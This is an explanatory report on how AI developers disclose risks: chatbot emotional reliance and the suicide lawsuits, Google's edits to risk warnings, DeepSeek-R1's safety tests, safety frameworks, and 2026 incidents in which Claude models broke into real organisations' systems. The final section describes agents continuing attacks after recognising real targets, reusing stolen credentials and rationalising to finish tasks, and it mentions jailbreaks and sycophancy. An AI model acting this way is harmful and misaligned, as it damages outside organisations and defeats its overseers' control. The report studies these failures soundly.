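In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's standard model, and users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the protest, found that some users felt they were losing a friend. One, who called the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." These users resemble the testers whose language OpenAI had noticed a year earlier, but had spent far longer with the model.

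Psychologists disagree about what to call such bonds. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies on robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that these connections can mean a lot to people, but found no proof of attachment in the psychological sense or of a distinct addiction.

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of users had conversations that indicated heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so each of the first two groups included roughly 1.2 million people and the third about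 560,000.

These figures are the company's own estimates of signals that it describes as rare and hard to measure, and they don't show whether ChatGPT caused the distress. Many people think about suicide whether or not they use a chatbot, so the figures indicate how many people in distress use ChatGPT. The number it harms could be much smaller.

The lawsuits allege that chatbots caused harm. On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over his death that April. They allege that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI denies responsibility. In a later case, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide, as CBS News reported in *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits on 16 October,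 one over the death of a 15-year-old.

By 1 December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that the families do not yet know whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible.

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that many of the accusations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers and social media. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints against the company at about the same time.

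The warning about emotional reliance counts as a hit, though it is uncertain how harmful the attachment is in itself. The deaths are harder to score. If courts find that the chatbot contributed to them, they would be a miss for the GPT-4o passage, which did not mention suicide, and a partial hit for the GPT-4 card, which covered advice on self-harm. Some of these cases may stay unresolved even after a verdict, because a chat log is evidence of what a model wrote to someone, but not of what that person would have done without it.

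### Mental-health tests in the cards

According to the *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI said in the original system card, when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, that it was still working on better tests for emotional distress. It updated the model on 3 October, after consulting more than 170 mental-health experts. The addendum, published on 27 October, introduced two new sets of test conversations, one on emotional reliance and one on mental health, 14 months after the warning in the GPT-4o card.

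The updated model followed OpenAI's policy much more often than the August version. The share of compliant answers rose from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence, from 27% to 92% for psychosis and related symptoms, and from 77% to 91% for suicide, The Decoder reported. OpenAI wrote the policy and ran the tests itself. It chose difficult conversations, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary chats go wrong. Still, the model it released in August, three months after promising to let behaviour problems block a launch, broke the policy in about half of the difficult conversations about emotional dependence.

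OpenAI then made these subjects part of its baseline safety tests for future models, according to The American Bazaar, and repeated the tests in the GPT-5.1 card. By August 2026 it was also testing models in long conversations with simulated users that react to what the model writes. The *GPT-5.6* card (2026) reports the share of the model's messages that followed policy across the whole conversation, whereas earlier tests judged only the last message. The newer method comes much closer to testing for the danger described in 2024, which concerned effects over time.

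OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) followed on 23 September. More than 80 licensed experts helped develop this public test, which covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as crises. OpenAI said most earlier tests had focused on emergencies. It included both MentalHealthBench and the simulated conversations in its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* card (2026) of 7 October and in the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) later that month.

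In August 2026, Transluce, an independent research group, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of models from several companies. GPT-4o, Anthropic's Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations. The newest models did so in 2% to 36%, and they almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. Many would still help with creative writing about suicide when details suggested that users were writing about themselves.

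Transluce could access the older models only through the developer API, so it may not have seen exactly what ChatGPT's users saw in 2024 and 2025. It also worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under signed agreements and disclosed their terms.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated the day the October GPT-6 card was published, is much more critical. The institute tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI introduced a mode for teenagers, and rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for anyone under 18. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, without triggering any alerts. A system card can miss this kind of failure because OpenAI runs many of its safety tests on the model without the product's surrounding safeguards, and parents depend on both.

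### Would a threshold have stopped GPT-4o?

OpenAI could fairly reply that nobody had a ready-made test for emotional reliance in 2024. Two months after the GPT-4o card, *I Am the One and Only, Your Cyber BFF* (Cheng, DeVrio and colleagues, 2024) described human-like behaviour in AI systems as common but understudied, and called for better tools to measure and reduce it. Even with a good measure, OpenAI would have had to decide how much attachment is too much. Some lonely people may be better off with a chatbot to talk to, and there is no similar benefit to consider when testing whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

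Still, useful measurements were possible. Researchers had measured sycophancy by 2023, and OpenAI was able to survey thousands of people about persuasion. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* tested GPT-4o and three rival models over longer conversations. Relationship-building behaviours were the most common kind in all four. Validating the user was one of only two behaviours that appeared in more than half of every model's messages. The paper came out in February 2025, two months before the sycophantic update.

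A threshold would have stopped GPT-4o only if OpenAI had set it strictly enough. Transluce's results suggest that a limit based on the best models of 2026 would have blocked GPT-4o, but also Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, which other companies released a year later. A company choosing a limit in 2024 would probably have picked one that the models then available could pass. It would also have had to test every update, since GPT-4o's best-known change for the worse came almost a year after launch, in an update OpenAI considered too subtle to announce.

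In May 2025, OpenAI said it would block launches on indirect evidence even when trials with users looked good. In August 2026, it released GPT-5.6 Sol even though the model had done significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. The company noted that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would keep monitoring the model and investigate why the two results differed. The decision can be defended, because the simulated users were deliberately difficult and the trials looked for bad answers, which is a better check than the user approval OpenAI had relied on in April 2025. But OpenAI's discussion of the self-harm result gives no score at which it would have held the model back.

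## How reviewers changed what was said about risk: Google in 2020 and DeepSeek in 2025

In 2020, reviewers inside Google asked the company's researchers to soften or remove warnings in papers about AI. In 2025, referees for the journal *Nature* asked the Chinese company DeepSeek to add safety information missing from its paper on R1, a language model that works through problems step by step, and DeepSeek did so. Readers normally see only the final version of a risk section, but in these two cases they can compare at least part of it with what the authors wrote first.

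### Google's review of "sensitive topics"

Google already checked its researchers' papers before publication, for example to protect trade secrets. In 2020 it added another check, which three employees told Reuters began in June. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before they took up topics such as face analysis or the classification of people by race, gender or political affiliation, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), which drew on internal documents and interviews. The list also included the oil industry, China, religion, self-driving vehicles, recommendation systems and bias in Google's own services, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020).

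Reuters found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively. One paper was about recommendation systems, such as the one that picks videos on YouTube. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. A draft had raised concerns about disinformation, discrimination, a lack of variety and political polarisation. The published version instead said that such systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content.

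Another paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training data, including a page of a *Harry Potter* novel. According to a Reuters source, a draft said this might infringe copyright or break European privacy law, and the authors removed the mention of these legal risks after the company's review. In a third paper, on translation, the authors softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes.

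The story relies partly on unnamed employees, and Google declined to comment for it. Google also had an ordinary reason to cut the legal passage, since researchers aren't lawyers and a plaintiff could quote the paper against the company. But the cut removed a warning that was also missing from the GPT-3 paper, published the same year. Barnett and colleagues suspected that companies were similarly cautious in their papers on music generation.

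### The dispute over "Stochastic Parrots"

The best-known case concerned *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which presented no new model. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru then co-led Google's Ethical AI team. They and their colleagues asked whether language models can be too big, reviewed earlier research, and argued that larger models bring several kinds of risk.

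| Risk | What Bender and colleagues argued |
|---|---|
| Environment | By one estimate, a single training procedure emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person |
| Unequal costs | People who gain least from the models, such as residents of the Maldives, suffer most from climate change |
| Unequal access | A gain of 0.1 points on a translation test could cost $150,000 in computing |
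| Biased data | Internet text over-represents young people, rich countries and dominant views, including racist and misogynistic ones |
| Undocumented data | Developers collect more text than anyone can check or describe |
| Misdirected research | The pursuit of benchmark scores draws effort away from real language understanding |
| Misplaced trust | People find meaning in fluent text that has none behind it |
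| Abuse | Models repeat derogatory and extremist language, which can lead readers to discriminate |

In October 2020, the four authors submitted the paper to a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*. Google then told the authors it employed to withdraw the paper or take their names off it.

Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, gave the company's reasons in an email to staff. He wrote that the authors had sent the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, instead of the required two weeks, and that they had ignored too much relevant research. He said they had discussed the environmental impact of large models without mentioning later gains in efficiency, and bias without mentioning recent work on reducing it.

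Gebru said that Google would not tell her who had objected or let her discuss the objections with them. She said she would remove her name from the paper if Google met certain conditions, and would otherwise agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation. Gebru said on Twitter on 2 December that the company had fired her, and she maintains this. Colleagues who defended her said that Google often approved papers at the last minute.

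Dean was partly right about energy. In April 2021 he and other researchers, mostly at Google, published *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. The paper argues that the 284-tonne estimate was 88 times too high for the Google system it described. Bender and colleagues had quoted the estimate correctly from an earlier study, and nobody had published the correction when they wrote. Google's reviewers might have improved their paper by sharing what they knew about the company's energy use and asking for a revision, as referees normally do.

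The complaint about ignored research is weaker, at least against the published version, which cites more than 150 works, describes techniques for shrinking models and recommends tools for measuring energy use. Bender told the University of Washington's news service that the paper was the first exhaustive review of the literature on these risks. Asking authors for evidence on the other side is reasonable, but Google applied that standard to a paper about harms in the same year that one of its managers was asking for a positive tone.

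The conference accepted the paper nine days after Gebru lost her job. It lists four names, including "Shmargaret Shmitchell", an obvious pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-leader at Google and the first author of *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. According to the acknowledgements, seven people wrote the paper, and their employer required some of them to remove their names. Google's review changed the list of authors but did not keep the warnings from readers, and it brought them a much bigger audience. In the week after Gebru's announcement, search traffic for "large language models" went from zero to 100, presumably on a relative scale, according to Tech Brew's *Emily M. Bender Talks Large Language Models and the Future of AI* (2021).

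Later events supported two of the warnings. Bender and colleagues urged developers to build only datasets they could document, and researchers later found abuse images in LAION-5B. They also warned that readers would mistake fluent text for meaningful text, which is roughly what the New York lawyers who relied on ChatGPT did.

### DeepSeek's paper in January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 as a model that anyone could download. The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check. The final section lists four limitations:

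- R1 was worse than DeepSeek's previous model, V3, at some tasks, such as role play and calling other software.
- It sometimes mixed languages.
- It was sensitive to the wording of prompts, and examples in a prompt made its answers worse.
- It was little better than V3 at software engineering.

All four concern performance. The paper reports no safety tests, although DeepSeek had trained R1 to avoid harmful answers. It mentions the effect of that training only to explain why R1 did worse than V3 on a test of factual questions in Chinese: R1 refused to answer some of them. By the standard used for the other capability papers, the January version omits every risk to people.

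Within two weeks of R1's release, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that the model had failed to block any of 50 harmful requests when they used an automated method to get around its safeguards. Any later account of R1's safety was therefore partly a response to known problems.

### What the referees asked for

DeepSeek submitted the paper to *Nature*, and the model was already in wide use when the referees examined it. According to a September 2025 *Nature* editorial, *Bring us your LLMs*, the referees pointed out that the paper lacked information on safety tests. For example, it did not estimate how easily someone could build an unsafe model on top of R1.

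Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek also responded to the referees' comments by describing R1 in less human terms and adding details about its training data. The company told them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model's training data probably included some AI-generated text from the web.

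*Nature* published the referees' file with DeepSeek's paper. Since 16 June 2025, the journal has done this for every new submission it publishes (Nature, 2025). DeepSeek submitted its paper before then, when authors could choose whether to publish the file.

The published version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, has a two-paragraph ethics and safety statement. DeepSeek says that jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, can make R1 produce dangerous content such as plans for making explosives, and that R1's reasoning ability makes such plans more workable. It adds that anyone can remove a public model's protections by fine-tuning it, or training it further. The limitations section still deals with performance and training methods.

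| Risk | January version | *Nature* version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful or biased answers | Omitted | Tested |
| Jailbreaks | Omitted | Tested |
| Weaker safety in some languages | Omitted | Tested |
| More workable plans for causing harm | Omitted | Named |
| Removal of safeguards by fine-tuning | Omitted | Named |

### What DeepSeek measured

The tests fill about ten pages of the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). DeepSeek tested R1 alone and with the "risk control system" that it uses in its chat service. This system compares each user's message with a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation and 11 safety rules to V3, which judges whether the service should retract the answer.

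DeepSeek compared R1 with other models on six public safety benchmarks, where a higher score means safer answers. The results on one of them, HarmBench, were very different from those on the other five.

| Model | HarmBench | Average of the other five | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct (72B) | 83.0% | 97.8% | 95.3% |
| R1 with risk control | 89.3% | 96.1% | 95.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3% | 96.8% | 94.6% |
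| o1 | 84.0% | 95.6% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 96.1% | 92.2% |
| R1 alone | 35.0% | 96.1% | 85.9% |

In the ethics statement, DeepSeek describes R1's own safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. This holds on five of the benchmarks, but on HarmBench, R1 on its own scored less than half as high as GPT-4o, and its overall average was the lowest of the models compared. Its HarmBench score rose to 58% when the testers hid its reasoning and judged only the final answer, so some of the unsafe content was in the reasoning that R1 shows to users.

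DeepSeek attributes the low score to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". These can explain only part of the low score, because only 100 of HarmBench's 400 text questions concern copyright. If DeepSeek used the full set and R1 failed every copyright question, that would account for 25 of the 65 points it lost.

The comparison also favours the protected version of R1 because DeepSeek counted every automatic refusal by a risk control system as safe. Besides barring dangerous content, the rules of DeepSeek's own system require answers to comply with local policies and forbid instructions for getting around network restrictions. A refusal under those rules would count as safe even if the answer would have been harmless.

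DeepSeek extended its own set of test questions, sorted into 28 categories, to measure safety in many languages and resistance to jailbreaks. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reported that the company found open models particularly vulnerable to attack. DeepSeek recommends that developers who build services on R1 add a similar risk control system. This is sensible advice for honest developers, but someone who downloads R1 to cause harm will not follow it, so the relevant score for that person is the one for R1 alone. By September, people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

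### What the new section still lacks

The referees asked how easily someone could build an unsafe model on R1. DeepSeek acknowledged the danger but did not measure it, and the supplement lists no test of fine-tuning. DeepSeek also did not measure how much R1's reasoning improves a harmful plan, although OpenAI had made a similar comparison for GPT-4o.

*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a researcher's account of a critical commentary on the *Nature* version, raises further objections. The 83-page supplement gives the number of mathematics and coding problems used in training but doesn't say exactly where they came from, how DeepSeek collected them, or whether they raise copyright problems. The *Nature* version doesn't discuss who is responsible if the model produces something harmful. The researcher calls the safety evaluation very thorough but objects that the tests are static, while real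 attackers adapt. DeepSeek did test jailbreaks, but a fixed set of attacks can't show how R1 would hold up against someone who keeps trying new ones.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* gave DeepSeek an F overall, down from a D the previous winter, and an F for risk assessment. It found that DeepSeek had no published safety framework. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, but the grades came from seven outside experts who considered evidence available up to 3 June, including model cards and research papers. DeepSeek did not return the institute's survey.

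These grades make it unlikely that one round of peer review turned DeepSeek into a company that routinely examines severe risks. They don't show whether DeepSeek kept a safety section in its 2026 reports. The index grades companies on tests of dangerous capabilities, trials with human participants and testing by outsiders, so a company could publish another section like R1's and still get a low grade.

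### Would other reviewers have done the same?

The R1 paper is good evidence that referees can change a risk section, because the model was the same in both versions and *Nature*'s editorial links the added tests to the referees' comments. DeepSeek might have published some safety results anyway after the criticism in January, but probably not these results in this paper. The Reuters story is similar evidence that Google's internal review could change what papers said about risk, because it connects particular requests with particular edits.

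Company staff sometimes help to disclose risks, and outside reviewers sometimes let them pass. Google's reviewers wanted "Stochastic Parrots" withdrawn and the conference's reviewers accepted it, but at OpenAI, staff who worked on policy and misuse helped to make the GPT-3 statement the longest of 2020. Some of NeurIPS's ethics reviewers excused risks because they were common in the field. DeepSeek also volunteered R1 for review, when a company with more to hide could have left its paper as a preprint. Scientific American describes R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review.

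Both cases also became known because of unusual events. Google's policy attracted attention after a prominent researcher lost her job, but an author who deletes a sentence at a manager's request leaves no public record. Two cases can't show how often such changes happen or how review affects the average paper.

The two reviews differed in timing. Google's reviewers could act before publication, so a warning they deleted might never reach anyone. *Nature*'s referees saw R1 after its release, and the reviewed paper came out eight months after that release. They could give users a better account of the model, but it was too late to ask DeepSeek to fix the model before releasing it.

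## System cards of 2025 and 2026: company frameworks and the agent incidents

Google's reviewers and *Nature*'s referees changed risk sections one paper at a time, but at the leading AI companies, much of what goes into a system card now follows from the company's safety framework. In 2026, agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks by operating software themselves, broke into the computer systems of real organisations. The break-ins were an unplanned test of the system cards, and some of the companies responsible had recently published very detailed ones.

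### How a framework shapes a card

A framework is a set of if-then rules. The company picks a category of severe harm, such as biological weapons, and describes how capable a model would have to be to add seriously to the danger. Staff test each new model against that threshold, and if the model reaches it, the company has to add safeguards. In the system card, the company reports the tests, whether the model reached the threshold, and any safeguards it added. A risk outside the framework, such as emotional reliance in GPT-4o's card, has no threshold, and the company decides how much to write about it, if anything.

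OpenAI's framework now tracks three categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up the development of further AI. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. OpenAI rated its GPT-5.6 models High in the first two categories and below High in the third. By November 2026 the ratings had risen. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's commentary on that month's card, quotes OpenAI as rating both new models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Astra, the stronger of the two, was also the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for self-improvement. The card covers the three categories and their safeguards before the models' general behaviour and alignment.

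These ratings affect who can use a model. When an earlier Astra model reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, OpenAI said it would first open the most advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers and later extend it to more defenders.

Anthropic's cards are longer. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages. The two are forms of one new model, released in June 2026. Fable 5, for the public, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted.

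| Subject | Approximate pages |
|---|---|
| Alignment: the model's own conduct and the risk from it | 124 |
| Welfare of the model itself | 34 |
| AI research and development | 17 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 16 |
| Cyberattacks | 12 |
| Malicious use of agents, and attacks on agents | 11 |
| Suicide, self-harm and eating disorders | 5 |
| Political and social bias, and elections | 5 |
| Jobs, copyright, energy use | No heading |

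The framework explains most of this, but it does not require the 34 pages on whether the model is content, a subject that some Anthropic staff evidently care about. Anthropic included a chapter on cyberattacks partly because of a second policy, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in response to a Californian law.

System cards also describe tracked risks differently from other risks. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, the summary explains which of two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons the model had reached. It adds that the model had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold. For bias and users' wellbeing, the summary reports results broadly comparable to the previous Opus model's. It also discloses a bad result without attaching a threshold to it: of the models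 Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 was the least likely to refuse malicious requests when it worked as an agent without the usual extra safeguards.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) goes further in the same direction. Its 186 pages focus on three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment chapter takes up more than 60 pages and is written as a numbered argument, with claims such as that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It gives about two pages to another of these claims, that Anthropic has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong.

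In the Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also revealed that for eleven months, until April 2026, it had not run its biological weapons filters on contractors' conversations with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* put the number of conversations at 133 million. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the company had disclosed a lot that it did not have to. The missing filters count as a lapse only because Anthropic had promised in its framework to run them.

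Outside checks on these documents are still modest. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

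### Risks that no framework lists

A framework's usefulness depends on whether it has the right categories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

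Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had identified before. Their frameworks concentrate on categories chosen in advance, typically weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, and have no process for noticing new ones. All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Stelling and colleagues also found that measures against losing control of a model were very underdeveloped, and that companies mostly described research they hoped to do.

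The percentages are less harsh than they look. The researchers worked at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes risk management, and took their criteria from an earlier proposal whose lead author was also part of their team. They compared a very young practice with those of industries that have had decades to learn. They also scored written commitments, so a company that does more than it promises would get no credit for the difference. Their best evidence that the companies could do better is that a company would score 54% if it adopted the strongest commitment any of its rivals had made on each criterion.

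The near-zero result on unknown risks matters most for a system card, because its tests mostly cover questions that someone has already written down. Even a danger described in a card may have no test, as happened when OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o.

### Persuasion

OpenAI still tracked persuasion as a risk when it released GPT-4o, but dropped the category from its framework in April 2025. Under the new version, a tracked risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with earlier technology, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Within five months of OpenAI's change, another framework added persuasion.

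OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for models and users and by investigating influence operations. It also argued that many of the problems needed a society-wide response. This is partly reasonable, since a company can't protect an election by adjusting one model. But requiring harm to be sudden or irreversible excludes most slow harms almost by definition, including the emotional reliance that OpenAI had described eight months earlier. Incident databases also capture slow harms poorly, so a danger of this kind can be missing from both the forecasts and the records without anyone having shown that it is small.

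In September 2025 Google added "harmful manipulation" to its framework. It defined the danger as a model that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro that November, it assessed manipulation in a section of the safety report and concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

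Anthropic does something in between. The Opus 5.5 card reports a test of how well a version of the model with less safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. That version did better than Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. The test covers organised deception by people who misuse the model. Measuring whether a chatbot gradually changes the opinions of someone who talks to it every day would require a different test.

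OpenAI and Google had access to much the same research in 2025 but apparently disagreed about what a framework is for. OpenAI reserved its framework for sudden or irreversible catastrophes, while Google was willing to include a harm that builds up over many conversations.

### What the law requires

Lawmakers have started to set minimum contents for these frameworks. As Stelling and colleagues explain, companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, including for models they use only internally, and the state can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate their own policy. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California,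 according to *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026.

| Rule | Severe risks that developers must cover |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; other systemic risks the company identifies |
| California, SB 53 | Expert help with such weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model acting without meaningful human oversight; escape from the control of its developer or user |
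| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same as California |

OpenAI signed the European code, so it has to assess harmful manipulation for regulators even though its own framework no longer tracks persuasion. But the code mainly requires companies to report to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

California's definition is unusual because it includes cyberattacks that a model might commit itself, while most companies' chapters on cybersecurity are about people who use a model to attack others. But the law applies only to catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If a model broke into one company's database, the harm would be far below that threshold, and the developer would probably not have to report it as a critical incident either.

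None of these rules requires a developer of large models to write about jobs, copyright or energy use in a public risk assessment, though the EU requires separate documents on training data and copyright. The legal lists and the company lists are very similar because lawmakers drew on existing frameworks when they wrote the rules.

### Agents in real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three cases in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations.

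All three happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of data on a simulated network. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

- Opus 4.7 took login details and data from a company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
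- Mythos 5 put a harmful program on a public software site, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login details from one of them, which belonged to a security company, to get further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the intrusion. In August, while gathering records for METR, the company found a fourth case. An early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems in January after it was unable to abandon its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

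A separate case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of its exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was then its normal practice, so this case is harder to attribute to a faulty test environment.

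In July, Anthropic called the three incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had written in their reasoning that everything they met was part of a simulation. It revised that view in a longer assessment in September, writing that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with altered evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

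The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the rest of the conversation. These copies were much more likely to recognise the systems as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and called this "biased reasoning". It also identified a second problem, recklessness, which it described as a willingness to cause harm in order to finish a narrow task.

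### What the cards had covered

The Mythos 5 card treats cyberattacks by people and misconduct by the model as separate subjects. The cybersecurity chapter measures the model's skill and how well the safeguards stop users from exploiting it. About two pages under alignment cover destructive or reckless actions the model takes in pursuit of a user's goals. In the summary, Anthropic states that Mythos 5 still sometimes does this, and that analysis of its internal workings suggests it is aware of crossing a line.

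That warning is close to what happened. It identifies the model as the source of the harm and describes the circumstances, but doesn't mention that the victims might be outside companies. Earlier cards had warnings too. According to Anthropic's September assessment, its staff had already reported that Mythos Preview, an earlier model, took reckless steps such as searching for users' login details. They had also reported that Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation after describing the practice as unethical.

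| Danger | Treatment in the Mythos 5 card | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People use the model to attack others | Tested, 12 pages | Open warning; not what happened in these incidents |
| The model acts recklessly to finish a task | Tested, about 2 pages | Hit |
| The model treats real systems as a simulation | No heading | Miss |
| A faulty test environment lets the model reach the internet | No heading | Miss |

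The first of these misses is strange because the card devotes more than a dozen pages to models that recognise when they are in a test. Those pages discuss the risk that a model may behave well because it suspects it is being watched, making its test results look better than its real conduct. In Anthropic's incidents, the models instead behaved badly because they took, or claimed to take, the real world for a test. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and could not be solved within its limits.

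A warning should count as a hit only if it came before the incident, and some of these cards came after. Anthropic runs tests of this kind before a release, so Mythos 5 had probably attacked the outside systems before the company published the card in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which has sections on agentic safety and alignment, came out in February, a month after the unnoticed attack by an early version of that model. Anthropic identified the first three incidents on 24 July, the date on its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which reports "no new concerning alignment properties". That statement was about a different model and may well have been right, but the cards lacked facts that were already in the company's records. The warning about Mythos Preview is better evidence of foresight than anything in the Mythos 5 card.

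In June, Anthropic judged the overall alignment risk from Mythos 5 to be "very low". The incidents are weaker evidence against this rating than they seem, because it is about catastrophic harm and they were serious but not catastrophic. The card's two new scenarios for such harm involved a model that undermines research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments. A list of risks that starts from catastrophes can easily leave out harm to an ordinary company with a weak password.

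The framework also had a more practical effect on the incidents, because testers had to switch off Anthropic's main safeguards against cyberattacks, filters that block dangerous requests from users. They were deliberately asking an unreleased model to attack things, and the filters would have kept them from measuring what it could do. Anthropic later found that the filters on Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth.

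### OpenAI, Google and Meta

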